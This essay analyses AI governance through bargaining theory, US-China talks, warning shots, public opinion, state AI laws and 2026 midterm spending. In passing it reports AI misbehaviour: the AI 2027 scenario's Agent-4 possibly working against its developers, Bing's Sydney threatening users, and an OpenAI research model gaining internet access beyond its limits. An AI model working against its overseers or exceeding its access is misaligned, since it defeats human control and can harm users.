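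Suppose two governments are negotiating limits on AI, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban). The first would accept anything from 20 to 70, and the second anything from 40 to 90.

| Who has to approve | Country one accepts | Country two accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments only | 20–70 | 40–90 | 40–70 |
| Also country two's legislature, which rejects anything below 60 | 20–70 | 60–90 | 60–70 |
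| Instead, country one's legislature, which rejects anything above 30 | 20–30 | 40–90 | None |

A model with only the two governments would predict a deal in all three cases. In the last one, an analyst using it would wrongly attribute the failure to distrust between the countries. Two moderate legislatures can also block a deal together. If country one's legislature rejected anything above 50 and country two's rejected anything below 60, no deal could satisfy both, even though either limit alone would leave room for agreement.

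Putnam distinguished *voluntary defection*, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from *involuntary defection*, in which it can't deliver what it promised. The prisoner's dilemma covers only voluntary defection, but both kinds make a rival less likely to match a state's restraint. Some involuntary defection is easier to guard against than secret cheating, because a failed vote is usually public and a treaty can take effect only after both sides have ratified it. A legislature's later refusal to pay for inspections would be harder to plan for.

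Domestic politics can also make agreement easier. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Each policy already had supporters inside its own government, but they had been losing the argument. Foreign pressure strengthened them. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt appeared to accept the stimulus reluctantly but privately welcomed it. A government that wanted to restrain its own AI companies might likewise find a foreign demand useful.

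Putnam showed that a divided country can accept more deals than a united one. Suppose 45 per cent of legislators would accept a cap on computing power but not a ban on certain military uses of AI, 45 per cent would accept the ban but not the cap, and 10 per cent would accept either. Each proposal would then win 55 per cent of the vote if the alternative were no agreement. In a more united legislature, where 90 per cent would accept only the cap, the ban would fail.

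How legislators vote also depends on what they think will happen without a deal. People who expect to lose little without one will generally accept fewer agreements. Fear of uncontrolled AI should therefore widen a win-set, while confidence that one's own country will win the race safely should narrow it.

### Tied hands and public promises

A hostile legislature can help the negotiator it restricts. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to make concessions. Suppose the two governments in the example above always settle on the midpoint of the possible deals. Without legislatures, they would agree on 55. Country two's legislature raises that to 65, which its government will welcome if it wants strict limits. Country one's legislature could have lowered the 55 to 45 by rejecting anything above 50, but it rejects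 anything above 30, which leaves no possible deal.

During talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Negotiators can exaggerate such constraints, and Putnam noted that governments are often badly informed about each other's domestic politics. He also argued, following Schelling, that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to convince others that domestic politics limits what they can accept.

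Leaders can make it harder for themselves to back down by making threats in public. In a 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers a political penalty at home, now known as an *audience cost*. Because a bluffing leader would want to avoid that penalty, a rival can learn more from a public threat than from a private one. He expected democracies to send clearer signals for this reason.

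The evidence on audience costs is mixed. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises in a 2011 article and found that leaders seldom made threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that voters cared more about the policy than about consistency. Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of great-power crises also found little sign that audience costs had decided them. These findings can all be true, since leaders who expect to be punished for breaking a clear commitment have good reason to stay vague. Secrecy adds a further difficulty for AI agreements, because voters can't punish a leader for breaking a promise about training runs they never hear about.

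### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

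Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", but said the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

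The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

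An incident channel could help with private information, since each side could ask about an alarming event before reacting to it. The understanding on military AI does little to solve the commitment problem, because neither side has described a way to verify compliance. It is also unlikely to create audience costs, because it is so vague that voters would struggle to tell whether a leader had broken it. Leaders can make such arrangements without a vote in either legislature, so the talks are weak evidence about whether a binding limit would win domestic approval.

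### Ratifying a binding limit

In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as Richard Nixon did for the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles. Presidents can make some commitments on their own authority, but a successor can usually drop these easily. A cap on AI training would have to bind private companies as well as the government, so it would probably need new legislation whichever route the president chose.

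Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The Communist Party controls that body, so the formal vote is unlikely to stop a deal the leadership wants. Under Putnam's broader definition of approval, a deal could still face opposition from the armed forces, ministries or companies whose cooperation it would need.

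This difference could give American negotiators an advantage, since they can point to the Senate and ask for better terms. It also gives China a reason to doubt that an American president can deliver. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to give up a method of valuing imports for tariffs, but Congress refused to abolish it. Putnam noted that a negotiator who doubts the other side's ability to ratify will ask for larger concessions to compensate for the risk, which could cancel the advantage of needing the Senate's approval.

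## The public as a reaction: warning shots and backlash in AI strategy writing

Putnam's legislators have aims of their own and can refuse a deal. The public usually has a smaller part in essays, scenarios and war games about AI. It stays in the background until something frightening happens, then demands action. Writers on AI risk call the frightening event a *warning shot*, meaning a limited accident or misuse that they expect to make people take larger risks seriously. The idea assumes that the event will alarm people, who will then press politicians to regulate. This treats the public as a reaction function, like the countries in Richardson's equations.

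An accident may be unlikely to lead to regulation even if each step in between is likely. If accidents cause alarm 70 per cent of the time, alarm becomes pressure 70 per cent of the time, and pressure produces regulation 70 per cent of the time, an accident leads to regulation only about a third of the time.

### Fear in Washington

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicts that the American government will have started a project to build AGI, comparable to the Manhattan Project, by sometime between late 2026 and 2028. In his chapter on this project, he expects people to be scared once they feel what is happening, but the people he describes are in the Pentagon and congressional briefings. He lists "key warning shots" among the things that will determine when a consensus forms, but doesn't say what they might be. He expects the government to respond late and clumsily, as he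 thinks it did to Covid-19 and, at first, to the atomic bomb.

In Aschenbrenner's account, alarm leads to a national effort to build superintelligence before China does, not to restraint. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a period he compares to fighting a war. He suggests the trigger may be the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American laboratories, which would make officials afraid of losing the race rather than of the technology itself.

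In this chapter, voters can influence events only through Congress, which would probably have to approve the spending. Employees would lose influence too, because the government would vet and monitor the core researchers and limit their freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner also argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. If he is right, employees might be unable to stop a coup by refusing to work.

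### A backlash followed by a committee vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the public a much larger role. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest in Washington because they fear for their jobs. By July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. The White House knows that AI is unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, and then concentrates on beating China.

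In October 2027, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers warn that their most advanced system, Agent-4, may be working against them. The public is furious, and Congress issues subpoenas. The government then sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

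The scenario branches into two endings at this decision. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the danger turns out to be real. In the other, development slows and humans remain in control. The same leak, protests and subpoenas precede both endings. Public anger helps create the committee, but the outcome then depends on its ten members, and the vote would be reversed if two of them changed sides.

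OpenBrain's employees have more direct influence. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest. Months earlier, OpenBrain had sidelined or dismissed staff who sympathised with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. The company therefore anticipates what its employees will do, as one player does with another. It has no comparable concern about the public, which doesn't know what the company is building.

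*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (AI Futures Project, 2025) responds to critics of the AI 2027 scenario. Some critics thought the scenario underestimated public discontent, while another thought the public would fail to take even very advanced AI seriously. The paper defends the scenario's forecast of a limited response to AI systems that can hack, partly by arguing that companies would keep the most frightening capabilities secret.

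The reply also shows how a scenario built from the most likely event at each stage can leave out the public, even when some disruption is likely overall. In the AI Futures Project's hypothetical example, public unrest, a market crash and a war over Taiwan each have a 30 per cent chance of slowing AI down. None is likely to do so on its own, so the main scenario leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one slows AI down is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

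Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued that a societal backlash would be one of several forces slowing AI progress as the technology became more important. The AI Futures Project agreed that the effect was real but expected the decisive research to take about a year and to happen mostly behind closed doors, before most people had used the resulting systems. Leicht had anticipated this answer and argued that investors and governments would keep increasing their support only if AI was already succeeding in widespread use. The group replied that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for a year. How much the public matters in this dispute depends on whether companies can finance the last stage of development without selling the systems it produces.

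### Elections decided by dice

In a war game, players make the choices that a scenario's writer would otherwise make. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game has four teams, usually of two or three people. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity.

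No team plays the public. Every two turns, or four years of game time, a dice roll decides the American presidential election. The person running the game adjusts the odds for conditions such as the economy or unrest over unemployment. A separate score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, as harms from AI go unaddressed and the two countries act against each other. If the American government tries to nationalise a company, a further check can represent opposition in Congress.

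The public can therefore remove a government in this game, but it can't make demands. Elections still matter a great deal, because American players spend turns trying to get re-elected and a change of president can wreck an international agreement. AI becomes the deciding election issue in only a few games, near the end.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried other kinds of team in early, unstructured versions of the game. Teams without advanced AI research or a role in governing it had few actions available and seldom changed the outcome much. The researchers take this as a reason to think a four-team game can be realistic, although they also say a larger game with many more actors would be worthwhile.

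This is weak evidence that other groups don't matter. The person running the game decided what each freeform action achieved. If that person didn't think a union could halt a product launch, the players representing the union had no way to show otherwise. The same caution applies to the finding that governments were slow and reactive, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Most participants knew more about AI than the general population, and they tended to be young, well educated and fairly affluent.

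In almost every game, the person in charge explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. This result is harder to attribute to the rules. The players faced a rival, but nobody in the room represented the people who would suffer if the system failed.

### From accident to alarm

Critics of the warning-shot idea argue that calling an incident a warning is a conclusion. People see a machine behave badly, and whether they take that as a warning depends on what they already believe such behaviour could lead to. A warning shot also does limited damage by definition, so it is easy to dismiss as a bug or as proof that the safeguards worked. Someone who thinks harmless malfunctions are equally likely whether or not AI is manageable has no reason to change their mind after seeing one.

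In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users. People who already worried about AI took this as an early sign that developers could not control their systems, but many others treated Sydney as a joke. Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

Even a deadly accident may be hard to interpret. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development illustrate this with an imagined disaster in which an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment kills thousands of patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators identify the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. These campaigners conclude that an accident will persuade only people who already understand what it would mean. They therefore want to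 do the slow work of persuasion beforehand, and they object to colleagues who simply hope that a disaster will change people's minds.

A more optimistic argument, which appeared in 2026, is that no disaster is needed. On this view, many people are inattentive rather than indifferent, and job losses or public statements by experts could get their attention. Politicians also have a reason to act early, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Supporters point out that governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

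The nuclear example only partly supports this view. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the United States began a full-scale programme in late 1941, so officials did act without an accident. But they acted by building the bomb, and they kept the programme secret from the public and most of Congress. American and Soviet proposals for nuclear disarmament came in 1946, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

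### From alarm to pressure

People can worry about AI for years without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that in various polls about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady. Yet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, a widely reported statement that AI could cause extinction, and an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. They rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

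The researchers explain the difference partly by how easily people can imagine each harm happening to them or their families. They also tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about human extinction had the least in every demographic group.

The search data are consistent with a warning shot, but an unusual one, because the harm did not resemble the scenarios about rogue superintelligence and affected families one at a time rather than thousands of people at once. Searching also takes little effort, and a message test can't show who would later join a campaign or change their vote. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work.

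### From pressure to regulation

Legal and political responses quickly followed the chatbot reports. In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had played a role in his death. Within about a week, the company said it would introduce parental controls. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots, and bereaved parents testified before a Senate subcommittee. In October, California's governor signed a law requiring such chatbots to have safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts and extra protections for children.

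The October law came less than two months after the August reports, but a state senator had introduced the California bill in January, seven months before the Raine family sued. Another mother had already sued over her son's death in 2024. So when the public began paying attention, parents were willing to testify and a bill was ready to pass. A modeller who saw only the August reports and the October law would overestimate how much a sudden scare can achieve on its own.

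The law also dealt with the harm that had caused the alarm, but did nothing to slow the development of more powerful systems. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for broader measures against AI risks, but there is little sign of that in this case.

Nuclear power is an older and better-documented comparison. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission within two weeks, and tens of thousands of people marched in Washington in May. The nuclear regulator issued no new operating licences for most of a year, and the industry created an organisation to inspect its own plants.

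Opponents of nuclear power had organised well before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. These groups could say at once what the accident meant, while the industry argued that its safety systems had prevented a disaster. In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied sudden disasters and found that such contests were common. After what he called a "focusing event", some organised groups try to draw wider attention to an issue and others try to limit that attention.

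American reactor orders collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. The accident later led to tighter safety rules and strengthened the opposition to nuclear power.

Alarm can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans were shocked to find themselves behind. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and approved large new spending on scientific education. An AI incident that revealed a Chinese lead could have a similar effect. Aschenbrenner expects something close to this.

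### Responses to decisions, and a developer's own pause

In 2026, some of the most visible opposition followed a business decision rather than an accident. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a protest after OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main supplier of AI services. A week earlier, hundreds of people had marched past the offices of several AI companies. When the protest against OpenAI took place, the company was reportedly already negotiating to add safeguards to its contract, after an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public. The protest therefore can't explain why the talks began, but OpenAI does seem to have cared about the wider reaction.

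About two months later, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* described growing hostility to AI over jobs, electricity prices, inequality and the environment. Graduating students booed speakers who praised AI, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. These grievances are ongoing, and no particular accident set them off.

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, an incident closer to a technical warning shot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It later said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI made the decision, and the immediate result was a change in its own practices rather than a law. The company may have expected criticism if it carried on, but the pause isn't evidence that public pressure caused it.

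### What a fixed reaction leaves out

The simplest reaction function would be

P = kA,

where P is public pressure for restraint, A is the severity of an accident and k is how strongly people react. This rule predicts no pressure at all without an accident, which the protests of 2026 contradict. A modeller could fix that by adding a constant, as Richardson did with his "grievance" term.

Treating k as a fixed number is harder to justify. Before Three Mile Island, activists had spent years trying to make people react more strongly to a nuclear accident, and the industry had an interest in making them react less. If people conclude from an AI incident that their country is falling behind, k may even be negative, because the incident produces pressure to speed up.

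Developers can also influence which accidents the public hears about. In the earlier two-company example, a penalty of 1 for going fast changed nothing, while a penalty of 4 at both companies made both careful. Suppose a backlash would impose a penalty of 5 on a company if the public learned that it had ignored its own researchers' warnings. If the chance of a leak is 20 per cent at each company, the expected penalty is 1 and both still go fast, but if the chance is 80 per cent, the expected penalty is 4 and both are careful.

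A company can lower the chance of a leak by dismissing likely whistleblowers, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Employees can raise it by agreeing to protect one another, and journalists by cultivating sources. Each chooses based on what the others are likely to do, so a model that fixes the chance of a leak in advance assumes the outcome of these choices.

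## Voters, polls and legislators in the United States

American voters usually have to go through elected politicians to change what an AI company does. Enough voters must dislike something about AI and care about it when they vote, and legislators must then respond with a law that changes the company's conduct. The model by Roussel and colleagues represents public fear as a single number, C, which leaves out these steps. In 2025 and 2026, some of the steps worked much better than others.

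### What Americans think of AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 46 per cent viewed AI negatively and 26 per cent positively. Axios reported that by May over 70 per cent of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was advancing too quickly. Republicans (68 per cent) were nearly as likely to think so as Democrats (77 per cent).

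Public opinion of AI has also worsened. Negative views in YouGov's polls rose from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in three years. Gallup found that the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 per cent, while the share who felt excited fell from 36 to 22 per cent, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

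Nearly 8 in 10 Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent, but there is little consensus on how to regulate it or whom to trust with the job (Rose 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*). Legislators therefore cannot tell from these polls which bill voters want.

### How much AI weighs in a vote

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they take. Polls in late 2026 differed widely on how salient AI was. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll that asked about AI and data centres directly. Gallup (2026) uses an older question about the country as a whole and publishes the monthly answers in its *Most Important Problem* table.

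| What the poll asked | Source and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI and data centres were a factor in the respondent's vote for Congress | Poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, around the November election | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |
| The most important issue in deciding the respondent's vote (free choice) | New York Times/Siena, cited by Hashim and colleagues, October | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
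| "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (open-ended) | Gallup, early autumn | 1% named advances in computers or technology; AI had no category of its own |

The results differ because respondents answered different questions. Someone who has to name one issue will usually pick something more pressing than AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in October. Someone answering the first question can call AI a major factor and say the same of many other issues. Even on that question, more respondents cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI. Before the election, groups funded by the AI industry argued that AI was not shifting votes, while AI safety groups insisted that it was. Hashim and colleagues place the truth somewhere between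 the two claims.

None of these questions measures how many votes AI changed. Suppose 100,000 people vote and one candidate is on course to win by 1,500. If 2,000 of that candidate's supporters switch sides over data centres and 1,000 of the opponent's supporters switch the other way, the margin moves by 2,000 votes and the opponent wins by 500. Only 3 per cent of voters have switched, and AI may have decided their votes only because they otherwise had little preference between the candidates.

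An issue can also influence politicians without changing any votes. If both candidates adopt the popular position on AI, voters who care about it have no reason to prefer either.

### The 4 per cent forecast

*AI 2027* makes a testable forecast of public alarm. It predicts that only 4 per cent of Americans will name AI in answer to Gallup's question in 2027, when the scenario's AI systems can hack on their own. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, defended the figure partly by noting that Gallup's results are hard to move. Climate change, which worries many people, had scored 1 per cent the month before.

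In early autumn 2026, 1 per cent of respondents named technology of any kind, so nothing yet suggests that 4 per cent is too low. But the poll may understate concern about AI, because a person who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment".

A low score is also weak evidence of how far the public can restrain developers. Within weeks of the latest Gallup figures, American voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A ballot measure covers one subject, so people can vote against a data centre without considering it more important than the price of food. The forecast could therefore prove correct even if the scenario underestimated the public's response.

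### Whether average voters influence policy

Even strong public opinion may not change the law. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, provides the best-known evidence. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then compared the possible influence of the views of people with middle incomes, the views of people richer than 90 per cent of the population, and the positions of 43 interest groups and industries.

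The views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on their own. But when Gilens and Page also accounted for the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income views was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated effects were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Policy changes were adopted about 18 per cent of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported them, and about 45 per cent of the time when four-fifths did.

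Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people because their views are closely correlated with those of the affluent. Peter Enns pointed out that middle-income people can be well represented even if they have no separate influence.

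Gilens and Page accept that average citizens often get the policies they want, but regard this as a coincidence that depends on the affluent wanting the same policies. Gilens had earlier found that when the two groups' support for a policy differed by more than 10 percentage points, policy followed the preferences of the affluent.

The data end in 2002, and an average across all policies can't show what will happen with AI. But both sides' findings are a reason to ask whether organised groups and well-off people share the public's unease. Gilens and Page also found that the American system favours the status quo. Even when about 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. Opponents of a new AI law therefore start with an advantage, whichever side they are on.

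### The attempts to override state laws

This advantage helped supporters of regulation in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, the ban's supporters, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where a 2024 law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions. She abandoned the deal within a day, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

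The unlikely coalition of opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, musicians, unions, AI safety organisations and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon. Governors wanted to protect their states' powers, and musicians wanted to protect their voices. They didn't have to agree on how to regulate AI, only that states should remain free to do it. Many of them were also organised and influential, so the result doesn't contradict Gilens and Page. The 99–1 vote also doesn't show how senators felt about the ban itself, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

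Supporters of an override failed again in late 2025, when they tried to attach one to the annual defence bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump then told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he also asked officials to draft a federal statute that would. The draft was to exempt state child-safety laws, which removed one of the coalition's main objections.

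The leading AI bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, combined an override of state AI laws with federal rules for the most advanced models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House. Transformer covered it under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and the bill had not become law by the November elections.

A bargaining model can explain why the offer improved. In 2025 the companies' allies asked states to give up their powers and offered no federal standards in return. Each new state law leaves companies worse off without a deal, which should make them more willing to accept federal rules in exchange for an override of state laws. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that a software trade association responded to California's new law by calling for a single national framework.

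### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Several AI companies and investors opposed SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice.

SB 53 began in early 2025 with little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing facilities. After the experts reported in June, its sponsor, Scott Wiener, added duties to publish safety information. Later amendments removed a requirement for outside audits, and Newsom signed the bill in September.

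The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model.

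New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. In December, headlines in Transformer described Governor Kathy Hochul as gutting it and trying to turn it into SB 53. She signed it later that month on condition that legislators amend it. The law takes effect in January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | RAISE Act, with Hochul's changes |
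|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Hochul's changes removed the only part of the RAISE Act that could have stopped a release. The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 on most incidents and repeat violations, and it creates an office to oversee developers. Colorado retreated further, repealing and replacing its pioneering AI law. Rose treats this as a sign that legislators struggle to keep up with the technology.

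The fines alone are unlikely to slow a large developer. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, so it took in about $1 million every 16 minutes. Most leading companies had also published safety plans before SB 53 required them. The law makes those plans enforceable, but a company that commits to little in its plan is unlikely to violate it.

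The whistleblower protections could matter more, because a high enough chance of a leak can make companies careful, as in the earlier two-company example. Legal protection for employees who report dangers should raise that chance, although nobody has measured by how much.

### Campaign money on both sides

A *super PAC* is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Two networks of them fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes their aims and donors. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant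 backing from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to one of its groups, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. A model that treats the AI industry as a single player would leave out this split.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a slightly lower count by The Intercept, which put spending on this race at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent in primaries.

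Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without gaining an opponent of regulation. The defeat may still have been useful to the industry, since other legislators were watching. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one of the industry's aims. Bores argued that the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI as an issue.

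Companies also try to influence legislators between elections. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. The industry group Build American AI advertised a list of more than 500,000 supporters, and Transformer found that the group had spent at least half a million dollars on ads to build the list. A legislator who hears from those supporters can't easily tell how many would have spoken up unprompted.

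### The midterm results

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

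Overall win rates can be misleading because a super PAC can choose races that its side is almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. However, crypto groups supplied most of the two industries' money, so that record is weak evidence about the AI groups alone.

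The same caution applies to groups that favour regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that one of them, Tomorrow Together, won all six races it entered. If each of its candidates had an 80 per cent chance of winning anyway, the group would have had a perfect record about a quarter of the time even if it changed no votes.

### Did AI move votes?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* both partly attribute the Democratic victories to voters' feelings about AI or data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton saw discontent with the administration's support for AI and large technology companies as a powerful influence, alongside anger over prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. Newton's examples include Gina Hinojosa,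 who won the Texas governorship after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio from a man he called "the face of data centers".

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, disagrees. He thinks AI played a role but didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

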